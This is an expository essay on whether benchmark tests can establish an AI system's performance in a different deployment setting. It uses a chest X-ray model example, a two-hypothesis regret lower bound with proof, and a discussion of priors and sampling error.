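# Can tests in one environment establish performance in another? Non-identifiability under distribution shift

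## Source, target and what it means to identify performance

An AI model that classifies chest X-rays scores 90% on a public benchmark, a fixed set of images with known diagnoses. A hospital wants to know how often the model will be right about its own patients. The same question comes up whenever people test a system in one place and use it in another, as when they test a driving program in a simulator before using it on roads, or a chatbot on exam questions before using it with customers. Sometimes more testing answers the question. But sometimes two accounts of the system fit every result the benchmark could produce and still imply different performance at the hospital, so more of the same testing cannot show which account is true. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. They call a difference between the data in the two places distribution shift.

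Performance can drop sharply between evaluation and deployment. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) cites a medical study in which language models reached 95% in evaluation and 34% in deployment. The drop can arise at several steps between a benchmark result and a claim with consequences. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) lists these steps: evaluators generalise the result to further cases, interpret it as evidence of a capability, extrapolate to new tasks, apply it to another system or site, and add assumptions about human review. Each step can be sound while the chain fails, for instance because the conclusion of one step concerns a different system or task from the one the next step starts with.

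### The hospital case in exact terms

The benchmark is the *source environment*, the setting where someone can run tests. The hospital's X-ray department is the *target environment*, the setting where performance matters. The *evaluator* is whoever runs the tests and draws a conclusion from them. Here it is the hospital's purchasing team, but it could also be an automatic procedure. The *scorer* is the program that only compares the model's answers with the answer key and returns a number.

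A *hypothesis* is a complete account of how the world, or the tested system, behaves in both environments. The hospital example needs only two. On the lung hypothesis, the model responds to cloudy patches in the lung tissue. On the marker hypothesis, it responds to a stamp that the clinics behind the benchmark put on some of their images. Suppose that in the benchmark the stamp appears on exactly those images that show a cloudy patch. Both hypotheses then predict the same answer for every benchmark image, so the score of 90% fits both. The hospital doesn't stamp its images, so the hypotheses predict different answers for hospital images that show a cloudy patch. This example is invented, but Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, cite earlier work on radiographs, where predictions varied between sites, as a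 sign that success on a benchmark can depend on contextual cues.

*ExpEvolve* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI agents that search for better programs, uses $p$ for the tested system, $e$ for the environment and $\theta$ for the hypothesis. One hypothesis is true, but nobody knows which. Moving from the benchmark to the hospital changes $e$ but not the true $\theta$.

The *observation model* $P_e(y \mid p, \theta)$ is the probability of each test result $y$, given the environment $e$, the system $p$ and the hypothesis $\theta$. Under both the lung hypothesis and the marker hypothesis, the system classifies a randomly drawn benchmark image correctly with probability 0.9 and incorrectly with probability 0.1. Two hypotheses are *source-indistinguishable* when, for every system, each possible source test has the same distribution of results under both hypotheses.

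*Performance*, $F_e(p;\theta)$, is the mean of the observation model, so for the hospital it is the share of patients the model would classify correctly. Suppose this share is 88% under the lung hypothesis. Under the marker hypothesis, the model would label every patient healthy because it would have no stamps to respond to. If 40% of the patients have pneumonia, it would be right for 60% of them.

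Equating the average score with performance assumes that the score measures what the hospital cares about. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks* distinguishes task assumptions, which concern whether the benchmark reproduces the conditions of use, from outcome assumptions, which concern whether its criterion corresponds to real-world results. Even if a benchmark used images just like the hospital's, its outcome assumptions could fail if correct labels did not change how doctors treated patients.

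*Regret* is the target performance of the best available system minus that of the system chosen, $\hat p$:

$$\text{regret} = \max_{p} F_{\text{target}}(p;\theta) - F_{\text{target}}(\hat p;\theta).$$

If the best model on the market would get 88% of the hospital's patients right and the hospital bought one that gets 80%, its regret is 8 percentage points. Regret is relative to the best available model, so a hospital that buys the best of several bad models has zero regret.

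### Identification and estimation

Suppose the evaluator had unlimited test results and therefore knew the full distribution of observations exactly. Would every admissible hypothesis that fits this distribution give the same value to the quantity wanted? If so, the quantity is *identified*. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, write the condition as an implication. Let $r(\theta)$ be the distribution of observations that hypothesis $\theta$ generates and $\tau(\theta)$ the quantity the evaluator is after. Then $\tau$ is identified if, for every pair of admissible hypotheses,

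$$r(\theta_1) = r(\theta_2) \implies \tau(\theta_1) = \tau(\theta_2).$$

Accuracy on the benchmark passes this test, but accuracy at the hospital does not. The lung and marker hypotheses imply the same distribution of benchmark results, yet hospital accuracy is 88% under the lung hypothesis and 60% under the marker hypothesis.

Whether performance is identified depends on which hypotheses are admissible. Sosa and Betancourt call a hypothesis admissible when it is compatible with substantive knowledge and with the assumptions that the analyst maintains. If the hospital learned that no clinic had ever stamped an image, it could rule out the marker hypothesis, and if no other rivals remained, performance would become identified without any new tests. This also makes it easy to cheat, because an evaluator who rules out rival hypotheses without grounds can make almost any quantity look identified.

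Estimation, by contrast, concerns how close an estimate from a finite sample is to the true value. A score of 90% has a standard error of 3 points on 100 images and 0.3 points on 10,000. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate of accuracy on benchmark images, but it doesn't help determine whether accuracy at the hospital is 88% or 60%.

Sosa and Betancourt mention a case that separates sampling error from non-identifiability, a survey of a disease with an imperfect diagnostic test. In a hypothetical town that tests every inhabitant, 20% test positive. If the test never errs, 20% of the town is ill. If it misses one ill person in ten and wrongly flags one healthy person in ten, then 12.5% is ill, because $0.125 \times 0.9 + 0.875 \times 0.1 = 0.2$. There is no sampling error because the town tested everyone, but prevalence is still not identified until someone finds out how often the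 test errs.

The same logic applies to safety testing. Suppose an AI system does no harm on any of $n$ test prompts. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), this result puts an upper limit on the rate of harm for prompts from the test distribution, but not on the rate in deployment. The paper constructs a case in which all the harm occurs in one region of prompts, which the tests almost never draw but which makes up nearly all deployment traffic. To rule out such a case, the evaluator needs a *linking assumption*, a claim about what stays the same, or changes only within limits, between source and target.

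The distinction between identification and estimation comes from econometrics. In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, Koopmans (1949) named identifiability and separated the errors of finite samples from the limits on what can be learned "even from an infinite number of observations". His first example was a market where infinitely many pairs of supply and demand curves fit the records of price and quantity, however long the records are. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, recounts that researchers then treated identification as a yes-or-no property for decades, until a literature that took shape in the 1990s turned to *partially identified* quantities, which the observations and assumptions confine to a range but not to one value. If the model might respond to patches and stamps in any proportion, the hospital's figure is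 partially identified and lies somewhere from 60% to 88%.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Koopmans ended his article by asking why anyone who only wants to predict should care about hidden structure. He answered that the distribution of past observations is enough as long as the structure behind it does not change. Once the structure changes, the forecaster can derive the new distribution only by applying a known change to identifiable parameters. A hospital whose images and patients matched the benchmark's in every respect would need no theory of how the model works, because the 90% would hold there too.

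*Shift Happens* (2021) defines distribution shift, or dataset shift, as any change in the joint distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. In the hospital example, $X$ is an image and $Y$ is a diagnosis. The usual classification of shifts comes from a 2012 review by Moreno-Torres and colleagues, and *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) restates its definitions.

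| Kind | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the mix of inputs, $P(X)$ | the diagnosis given the image, $P(Y \mid X)$ | The hospital's patients are older than the benchmark's |
| Label shift | the mix of outcomes, $P(Y)$ | the image given the diagnosis, $P(X \mid Y)$ | An epidemic raises the share of patients with pneumonia |
| Concept shift | the relation between input and outcome, $P(Y \mid X)$ | in the strict definition, $P(X)$ | After 2020, doctors may attribute to COVID-19 a pattern they used to label bacterial pneumonia |

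The COVID-19 example comes from the survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), which also lists prior probability shift and prevalence shift as other names for label shift.

Label shift is easy to confuse with concept shift, because a change in how common a disease is also changes what an image implies. Suppose that 80% of pneumonia patients and 10% of other patients show a certain patch. If 5% of all patients have pneumonia, about 30% of those with the patch have it. If an epidemic raises the share of patients with pneumonia to 30%, about 77% of those with the patch have it, even though the disease looks the same on film. Someone who knows the new share can correct the probabilities with Bayes' theorem, as *Shift Happens* describes. This correction does not work for concept shift, because the relation between image and disease has itself changed in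 an unknown way.

Definitions of concept shift differ on whether the distribution of inputs can also change. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) requires it to stay fixed, whereas *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) allows examples in which it changes. The latter's standard case is a changed threshold, as when a laboratory lowers the reading above which it reports a positive result, so that some samples that used to be negative are now positive.

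An evaluator can often observe that inputs differ between test and use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compared two public sets of adversarial prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real chatbot traffic. On a measure based on shared words, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries. This is good evidence that $P(X)$ changes, but similarity scores between prompts cannot show whether $P(Y \mid X)$ stays fixed. Classifying a shift correctly does not identify performance either. The stamped X-rays are a case of covariate shift if a cloudy patch has the same medical meaning everywhere, but the hospital still cannot tell whether performance is 88% or 60%, because the benchmark contains no image with a patch but no stamp.

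### Level, ranking and decision

The hospital might ask the evaluator for the *level* of performance, which is the share of its patients whom a given model will classify correctly. It might instead want a *ranking*, to know which of several models would do best there, or a yes or no on whether to deploy. These are different quantities $\tau$, and the same benchmark results can identify one without identifying another. Mukundan and colleagues make the general point that non-identifiability is specific to a target and a set of assumptions. Koopmans gave an earlier example, a market model in which the records show how much last year's income matters to demand relative to this year's, but give no information about how demand responds to price.

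Suppose model A would get 88% of the hospital's patients right under the lung hypothesis and 60% under the marker hypothesis, while model B would get 80% and 52%. The benchmark doesn't identify either model's accuracy at the hospital, but it does identify their ranking, because A leads by 8 points under both hypotheses. A hospital choosing between the two models would therefore do better with A whichever hypothesis is true. Whether A is accurate enough to use depends on the hospital's threshold. If A must exceed 50%, it passes under both hypotheses. If it must exceed 70%, it passes only under the lung hypothesis, and the benchmark can't show which hypothesis is true.

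Conversely, the hospital may know that both models clear its bar without knowing which is better. Suppose A and B get 88% and 80% on one hypothesis, and 78% and 85% on the other. The ranking flips, but both models clear a bar of 70% in every case, so the hospital can safely deploy either. Regret concerns which system ranks first. Chen and colleagues prove that if hypotheses that are indistinguishable in the source favour different systems in the target, no amount of source testing can guarantee a choice with low regret.

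Rankings have a practical advantage over levels. Chen and colleagues built a system that predicts which of two programs will score higher, rather than their exact scores, because a ranking is enough for the search, does not depend on the scale of the scores and is more robust to noise. But these advantages apply within one environment. Robustness to noise helps with estimation, though if two hypotheses fit the source results equally well and imply opposite rankings in the target, the ranking there is as unidentified as any level.

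A decision also requires information that no performance figure contains. Sosa and Betancourt observe that even well-calibrated probabilities don't determine an action until someone specifies the costs, the constraints and the available interventions. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. A 2016 study by Gulshan and colleagues found that a system did this with high sensitivity and specificity, measured against the judgments of ophthalmologists. Mukundan and colleagues accept this as support for the specific task of detection, partly because the disease has visible signs in the retina. They think further validation in a particular clinic is needed to establish whether the system can guide referrals or treatment there.

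Making a decision, however, can require less than establishing a level of performance. In the decision theory that Abraham Wald published in 1950, a rule maps data to an action and need not estimate anything first. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) points out that the concept of identification does not appear in Wald's theory. Manski likewise argues that when several hypotheses fit the evidence, a decision maker need not accept one and reject the rest. Where the evidence supports only a range of values, Mukundan and colleagues propose that regulators ask whether the proposed action remains justified throughout that range. Model A's performance could be anywhere from 60% to 88%, so the action is justified throughout the range if the required level is 50%, but not if it is 70%.

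## The two-hypothesis theorem and its proof

Chen and colleagues quantify how badly an evaluator's choice of system can turn out when the evaluator can run unlimited tests in the source environment but none in the target. Their result, which they call a non-identifiability barrier, concerns two hypotheses that cannot be distinguished in the source but favour different systems in the target.

The evaluator in the theorem runs $T$ source tests, one after another, and then selects one system, $\hat p$, for use in the target. We call $T$ the *budget*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing which system to test next, given the results so far, and which to select at the end. A policy may be randomized, and it may use complete knowledge of both hypotheses, including how every system would perform in the target under each. The evaluator doesn't know which hypothesis is true.

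### Statement

The theorem has four conditions. They concern two hypotheses, $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$, and two different systems, $p_0$ and $p_1$.

1. Source results are the same: $P_{\text{source}}(y \mid p, \theta_0) = P_{\text{source}}(y \mid p, \theta_1)$ for every system $p$ and every result $y$.
2. Both hypotheses are admissible, so the evaluator has no other grounds for ruling one of them out.
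3. The best choice in the target differs. If $\theta_0$ is true, $p_0$ beats every other system there by at least a margin $\Delta > 0$. If $\theta_1$ is true, $p_1$ does.
4. The policy has no access to the target. All its observations come from the source.

Then for every policy and every budget,

$$\max_{i \in \{0,1\}} \mathbb{E}_{\theta_i}[\text{regret}] \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta}{2}.$$

The condition on source results requires each system's possible results to have the same probabilities whichever hypothesis is true. It compares hypotheses, though it is easy to misread as a comparison of systems. Chen and colleagues illustrate the theorem by comparing systems, remarking that two machine-learning models often do about equally well on public benchmarks and then behave very differently elsewhere. Equal average scores are not enough to meet the condition, since an evaluator who can see which images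 a model got wrong may be able to tell the hypotheses apart from the pattern of errors. The condition also has to hold for every system, including those the evaluator never tests, whereas in the same paper's Theorem 3.3 the hypotheses agree only on the programs that the search tried.

Admissibility is easy to overlook because it appears in the paper only as $\theta_0, \theta_1 \in \Theta$, but the theorem depends heavily on it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), which reaches a related result for behavioural tests, explicitly assumes that the set of hypotheses contains some that agree on everything tested and differ elsewhere.

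Hypotheses can also differ and still favour the same choice. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) studies a central bank that uses past data to choose a path of interest rates. The data can fit many accounts of the shocks that moved the economy. In one of the paper's two settings, every rate decision takes the public by surprise, and an account affects the choice only through the response it implies to the bank's own policy shock. Accounts with the same response lead to the same path even if they differ on all the other shocks, so the theorem sets no lower limit on regret in that case.

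The formal statement in the paper's appendix omits the requirement that $p_0$ and $p_1$ differ, which the proof needs. If one system were best under both hypotheses, a policy that always named it would have zero regret. The informal version includes the requirement, so the omission is a slip in the write-up and is easy to fix.

### Proof

Write down everything that happens in one run of the policy: the first system tested, $s_1$, its result, $y_1$, and so on up to $s_T$ and $y_T$, followed by the final choice $\hat p$. This is the *transcript*. Let $h_t$ be the part of it that exists just before step $t$, and let $\pi$ stand for the policy's probabilities of choosing each system given the record so far. If $\theta_i$ is true, the probability of a given transcript is

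$$\mathbb{P}_i = \left[\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(s_t \mid h_t)\, P_{\text{source}}(y_t \mid s_t, \theta_i)\right] \pi(\hat p \mid h_{T+1}).$$

The proof shows by induction that transcripts have the same distribution under both hypotheses. Before any test the record is empty, so the claim holds. Suppose it holds up to some step. The policy then picks the next system by applying the same rule to the record under either hypothesis, and by the first condition the result of that test has the same distribution under both. So the longer record has the same distribution too. After $T$ steps the policy applies its rule once more to name $\hat p$, and this choice also has the same distribution under both hypotheses. The formula also shows this, because $\theta_i$ appears only in the factor $P_{\text{source}}$, which has the same value for $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$.

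The final choice therefore has a single distribution $Q$, whichever hypothesis is true. Let $Q(p_0)$ be the probability that the policy names $p_0$. If $\theta_0$ is true, any other choice has a regret of at least $\Delta$, and likewise for $p_1$ if $\theta_1$ is true:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}[\text{regret}] \ge \Delta\,(1 - Q(p_0)), \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\theta_1}[\text{regret}] \ge \Delta\,(1 - Q(p_1)).$$

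The policy names only one system, so $Q(p_0) + Q(p_1) \le 1$. Adding the two inequalities gives a total of at least $\Delta(2 - 1) = \Delta$, so at least one of the two terms is at least $\Delta/2$, which completes the proof. The bound does not depend on the budget $T$, and the argument holds both for noisy scorers and for scorers that always return the same number for the same system.

The argument is a case of the two-point method, a standard way of proving that no statistical procedure can succeed, which goes back to the statistician Lucien Le Cam. The basic idea, as *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) describes it, is to find two well-separated values of the unknown that nevertheless produce nearly indistinguishable data. *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) derives the simplest form of Le Cam's inequality. Whatever rule someone uses to guess which of two distributions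 produced the data, the probability of a wrong guess is, in the worse case, at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \lVert P_0 - P_1 \rVert_{TV}\right),$$

where the total variation distance $\lVert P_0 - P_1 \rVert_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P_0$ and $P_1$ give to any one event. Identical transcripts have a distance of zero. So under one of the hypotheses the policy fails to name the best system at least half the time, and each failure costs at least $\Delta$. Nor is it new to apply the method to someone who chooses each test in light of earlier results: *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (2024) recovers it within a general framework for interactive decisions. Chen and colleagues' contribution is to apply a known argument to a source and a target.

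A similar, older result comes from the study of *partial monitoring*, where a player acts repeatedly and receives a signal after each action, but not necessarily the loss it caused. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) calls a game globally observable if the signals allow the player to estimate the difference in loss between any two actions. If a game lacks this property, worst-case total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average regret per round never shrinks to zero. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012) credits this result to Piccolboni and Schindelhauer (2001). An evaluator confined to the source is in a similar position, because they see only source scores while the losses occur in the target.

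### Choosing between two systems

Suppose systems A and B both score 0.90 in the source. Under the *A-stable* hypothesis, A still scores 0.90 in the target, but B drops to 0.60. Under the *B-stable* hypothesis, these target scores are swapped. Every source test has the same distribution of results under both hypotheses. The margin between the target scores is 0.30, so the theorem gives a bound of 0.15.

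An evaluator who always chooses A has no regret if the A-stable hypothesis is true and a regret of 0.30 if the B-stable hypothesis is true. An evaluator who tosses a fair coin has an expected regret of 0.15 under either hypothesis. Choosing A with probability $q$ gives an expected regret of $0.30(1-q)$ under the A-stable hypothesis and $0.30q$ under the B-stable hypothesis, and the larger of these is smallest at $q = 1/2$. No policy has a better worst case than the coin, so the bound is tight. Even a million source tests followed by careful analysis would not improve on the coin's worst case, because those tests have the same results under both hypotheses.

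The 0.15 is an average over tosses, but a hospital buys one system once, and its actual regret will be either 0 or 0.30. *Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making with Privacy* (2026) proves bounds for this situation on the loss a procedure risks with a given probability. In the example, every policy has at least an even chance of losing the full 0.30 under one of the hypotheses.

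The example uses equal source scores, but the theorem does not require them. If A scored 0.95 and B scored 0.90 in the source under both hypotheses, the bound would still be 0.15. An evaluator who chose A for its higher source score would have a regret of 0.30 if the B-stable hypothesis were true.

The bound is less exact when the two margins differ. In the earlier hospital example where the ranking flips, A leads by 8 points under one hypothesis and B leads by 7 under the other. The theorem uses the smaller margin and gives a bound of 3.5 points. The best policy, which chooses A with probability 8/15, has an expected regret of about 3.7 points under both hypotheses.

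Adding a compromise system has a larger effect. Suppose the evaluator can also choose a system C, which gets 0.85 in the target under either hypothesis. The best system is still A or B, but it now leads C by only 0.05, so $\Delta$ falls to 0.05 and the bound to 0.025. Always choosing C has a regret of 0.05, and no policy has a lower worst-case expected regret. Summed over the two hypotheses, the regret is 0.30 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.10 for C. The total is therefore at least 0.10 for any policy, so the expected regret is at least 0.05 under one of the hypotheses. *Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making with Privacy* states its separation condition in this form, as a lower limit on the sum of the two losses for every possible choice.

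This version also repairs a technical weakness in the original. Chen and colleagues require the best program to beat every other program by $\Delta$. But renaming a variable in the best program gives a copy that performs exactly as well, so the best program's lead is zero. Taken literally, the condition fails in any collection that contains such copies. The repaired bound is unaffected because the sum of the two regrets is the same for a program and its copy.

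### Estimating the performance of one system

A hospital that already owns a model may want to know how well it will do, even if the hospital isn't choosing between models. The same reasoning applies without a rival system or a change of ranking.

Suppose the model's target accuracy is 0.90 under one hypothesis and 0.60 under the other, and that the two are source-indistinguishable. After any number of source tests the evaluator reports an estimate $\hat v$. By the same induction as before, $\hat v$ has the same distribution under both hypotheses. For any number $v$,

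$$|v - 0.90| + |v - 0.60| \;\ge\; 0.30,$$

because the distances from a point to the two ends of an interval add up to at least the interval's length. The inequality also holds for the averages over the possible values of $\hat v$. So the two expected errors add up to at least 0.30, and one of them is at least 0.15. An evaluator who always reports 0.75 achieves exactly this. In general, if the quantity of interest is $\tau(\theta)$, the worst-case expected error is at least half of $|\tau(\theta_0) - \tau(\theta_1)|$.

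Statisticians use similar bounds for other measures of error. *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation* (2014) bounds the error in estimating a distribution's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its draws are. If two distributions are too close to tell apart from the sample, every estimator has an expected squared error proportional to the square of the gap between their entropies. *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) proves a bound for bias, the systematic part of an error. If the data confine a quantity to a set of values, any estimator that averages some function of the observations has a worst-case bias of at least half the distance between the ends of that set.

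Accuracy is either 0.60 or 0.90 under the two hypotheses, so an evaluator who reports 0.75 to limit the worst-case error is certain to be wrong by 0.15. The hospital would learn more from a report that gave both possible values.

The barrier to estimation arises whenever the barrier to choice does, and in some other cases too. In the earlier example where model A beat model B under both hypotheses, a hospital that bought A had no regret. But A's accuracy was either 88% or 60%, so any estimate of it had a worst-case expected error of at least 14 points. The barrier to choice requires that $p_0$ lead $p_1$ by $\Delta$ under $\theta_0$ and trail it by $\Delta$ under $\theta_1$. Their difference in performance then shifts by $2\Delta$ between the hypotheses, so at least one system's performance must shift by $\Delta$ or more. No estimate of that system's target performance from source tests can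 have a worst-case expected error below $\Delta/2$.

### One bad hypothesis for each budget

Chen and colleagues state a slightly stronger theorem than their proof supports. They claim that for any policy, the same hypothesis, either $\theta_0$ or $\theta_1$, gives expected regret of at least $\Delta/2$ for every budget $T$. But the proof concerns transcripts of a fixed length. The distribution $Q$ of the final choice can change with $T$, and so can the hypothesis with the large regret.

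The printed statement is false for a policy that ignores all test results and chooses A after an even number of tests and B after an odd number. After 100 tests, the regret is 0 on the A-stable hypothesis and 0.30 on the B-stable hypothesis. After 101 tests, these values are swapped, so neither hypothesis has a regret of at least 0.15 at every budget. The correct order is the one given above: for every policy and every budget, there is a hypothesis under which expected regret is at least $\Delta/2$. The paper's Theorem 3.3 needs the same correction.

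The difference hardly matters to an evaluator who runs a fixed number of source tests. Whatever that number is, expected regret is at least $\Delta/2$ under one of the hypotheses, so running more tests cannot guarantee less.

Learning theorists have names for the two orders. In the classical PAC (probably approximately correct) model, a method must do well on the worst distribution of data, and, as *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) emphasises, this worst case may change with the sample size. *Universal* learning holds the distribution fixed while the sample grows. Some problems are universally learnable at an exponential rate but not learnable at all in the PAC sense. So an impossibility result that lets the bad case change with the budget could, in principle, still allow a policy whose regret eventually vanishes under each hypothesis.

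There are only two hypotheses, and at least one of them is bad at every budget. Since there are infinitely many budgets, at least one hypothesis must be bad at infinitely many of them. If that hypothesis is true, expected regret is at least $\Delta/2$ at infinitely many budgets, so it does not converge to zero. This meets the definition of a universal lower bound in *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026), which requires one fixed distribution to be bad at infinitely many sample sizes, but not at every size. For a policy whose final choice does not depend on the budget, such as always choosing A, the statement is true as printed.

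### Two proposed examples

Chen and colleagues offer two cases that are supposed to meet the conditions. In one, a system can predict labels from either a stable feature of the data or a shortcut feature that happens to go with the right answer in the benchmark, like the clinics' stamp. The two features always occur together in the benchmark but not in deployment. They describe $p_0$ as the system that uses the stable feature and $p_1$ as the system that uses the shortcut, and they take $p_0$ to be best under $\theta_0$ and $p_1$ to be best under $\theta_1$. If the same feature were stable under both hypotheses, the example would fail, because the system that uses it would do better in deployment whichever hypothesis was true.

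It works if the features swap roles between the hypotheses. Let A read feature $u$ and B read feature $v$. Under the A-stable hypothesis, $u$ is stable and $v$ is the shortcut, and under the B-stable hypothesis the reverse holds. Suppose half of all cases are positive. In the benchmark, $u$ and $v$ always agree, and they match the true label 90% of the time. In the target, the stable feature still matches the label 90% of the time, but the shortcut matches it 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A and B then have the figures used above. The benchmark data have the same distribution under both hypotheses, so the benchmark results of any system that reads $u$ and $v$ do too.

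The evaluator might instead build a cautious system that gives a positive label only when both features are positive. In the target environment, this system would be right 75% of the time under either hypothesis. Its regret is always 0.15, while the coin flip's regret is 0.15 on average, so the cautious system does not improve the worst-case expected regret.

The swap also has to be believable. Nobody thinks a stamp could be the lasting sign of pneumonia and a cloudy patch accidental, so a hospital could rule out that version of the B-stable hypothesis and choose the system that reads patches. The example is convincing when the evaluator cannot tell which feature is accidental, as with two lung-tissue textures that always appear together in the benchmark's images.

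The other case comes from circle packing, a common test problem for AI systems that search for better programs. The task is to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. Some researchers score candidates with a relaxed checker, which tolerates errors of about $10^{-6}$, and run an exact checker on the final answer. Chen and colleagues take the relaxed checker as the source and the exact one as the target. They assert that someone could construct two hypotheses that agree on all relaxed scores but disagree about which program is truly best, though they do not do so.

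It is hard to see what the two hypotheses would be about, because arithmetic settles whether a given set of circles overlaps. A person who has not done the arithmetic may be unsure of the answer, but the answer does not depend on any fact about the world that relaxed scores miss and only deployment would reveal. Anyone can do the arithmetic, so the evaluator has access to the target. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) even includes the checking function in its prompt as a helper, taken from the validation script of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-search system. A program written from this prompt can check its own output.

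The difference is also tiny. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes a search that used the relaxed checker. When the researchers adjusted the best packing to satisfy the exact checker, the sum of the radii fell from 2.63598310 to 2.63598284, about one part in ten million. If the exact checker rejected any overlap, a program that relied on the tolerance would score zero, but shrinking its circles slightly would fix this.

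Chen and colleagues' experiments do not test the theorem, because the evaluator that guides each search also scores its final result. Chen and colleagues leave transfer between environments to future work. The theorem's truth does not depend on experiments, but the paper provides no measured case in which a real benchmark and a real deployment meet the theorem's conditions.

### Prior probabilities

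A Bayesian statistician could object that the theorem concerns only the worse of two hypotheses, which need not be equally credible. Suppose the evaluator assigns the A-stable hypothesis a probability of 0.9 before any tests. The expected regret is then $0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.03$ for choosing A and $0.9 \times 0.30 = 0.27$ for choosing B. A is clearly the better choice, and its expected regret is far below 0.15.

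This is correct, and it does not contradict the theorem, because choosing A still has a regret of 0.30 if the B-stable hypothesis is true. But the source tests contribute nothing to the figure of 0.03. By Bayes' theorem, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing a record $h$ of tests are

$$\frac{P(\theta_0 \mid h)}{P(\theta_1 \mid h)} = \frac{P(\theta_0)}{P(\theta_1)} \times \frac{P(h \mid \theta_0)}{P(h \mid \theta_1)}.$$

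The last fraction equals 1 for every possible record, since source-indistinguishable hypotheses give each record the same probability. The odds therefore stay at 9 to 1 however many tests are run. Tests can still rule out other hypotheses. Suppose the evaluator starts with probabilities of 0.45 for A-stable, 0.05 for B-stable and 0.5 for a third hypothesis, on which A scores only 0.70 in the source. A long run of scores around 0.90 will eliminate the third hypothesis and raise the other two to 0.9 and 0.1, which keeps their ratio at 9 to 1.

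The influence of a prior usually fades as data accumulate. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) works through the standard example of estimating the mean of a normal distribution with known variance. The estimate is a weighted average of the prior guess and the sample mean, and the weight on the guess shrinks as the sample grows. If the prior counts for as much as one observation, its weight after 99 observations is 1%. Two people who start far apart therefore end up close together, but this does not happen when the hypotheses are source-indistinguishable. An evaluator who gave A-stable a probability of only 0.2 would choose B, and no amount of source testing would bring the two evaluators to agree.

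A subtler version of the objection is that data can be informative about an unidentified quantity if the prior connects it to an identified one, as Florens and Simoni (2021) argue in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*. Suppose the evaluator thinks A's source accuracy is equally likely to be 0.90 or 0.70. She gives A-stable a probability of 0.8 if the accuracy is 0.90 and 0.5 if it is 0.70, so her overall probability is 0.65. If source tests then show that the accuracy is 0.90, her probability for A-stable, which is a hypothesis about the target, rises to 0.8.

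However, they did so only by settling the source accuracy. Her prior already contained the step from there to 0.8, and no source test can check that step. *Robust Bayesian Method for Refutable Models* (2024) makes this division explicit by splitting a prior into an updatable part, the belief about the distribution of the data, and a non-updatable part, the belief about which underlying structure produced that distribution. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) likewise accepts that some priors allow this kind of indirect learning, and adds that the prior generally still matters however large the sample becomes.

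If nine in ten comparable systems had kept their benchmark accuracy at new hospitals, that would be good grounds for a prior of 0.9, though the evidence would come from those hospitals and not from the benchmark. The evaluator may not need a precise figure, because choosing A is better than choosing B as long as A-stable is more likely than not. The expected regret of choosing A is more sensitive to the exact probability, and rises to 0.12 if that probability is 0.6 instead of 0.9.

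## How non-identification differs from too few tests

In the hospital example, every benchmark image with a cloudy patch carries a stamp. Suppose the clinics sometimes forget the stamp, so that one benchmark image in 1,000 shows a patch but no stamp. The model will label such an image as pneumonia if the lung hypothesis is true, and as healthy if the marker hypothesis is true. One such image is enough to tell which hypothesis is true.

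An evaluator who runs 100 randomly drawn images has a 90% chance of missing all the unstamped ones. This is *sampling error*, and running more images fixes it. Another evaluator might take all his images from clinics that never forget the stamp. This is *poor exploration*, and he needs images from other clinics in the benchmark, not more from the same ones. If no clinic in the benchmark ever forgets the stamp, no selection of benchmark images can distinguish the hypotheses, so accuracy at the hospital is not identified.

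To tell non-identification from too few tests, an evaluator can list the hypotheses she cannot choose between and look for a source test whose results would have different probabilities under them. If she finds one, she can repeat it enough times to overcome the noise. If none exists, further source testing will not help her choose.

The answer depends on which tests the source allows. An evaluator who may edit the benchmark images can paint over the stamps and see whether the model's answers change. The lung and marker hypotheses are then no longer source-indistinguishable, even though nobody has collected any data from the hospital. (The paint might itself affect the model, so she should also paint over an empty corner and check that nothing changes.)

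Sampling error is the most familiar of these problems. Aiyer, Moran and Saho (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, note that in classification the error rate on a large enough independent test set reliably approximates the population error rate. An evaluator choosing among systems may need fewer tests if testing one system gives information about the others. Chen and colleagues show this for a search for the best of $K$ programs. If the programs' scores are unrelated, the number of tests needed grows in proportion to $K$. If each score is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, a number proportional to $d \log K$ is enough.

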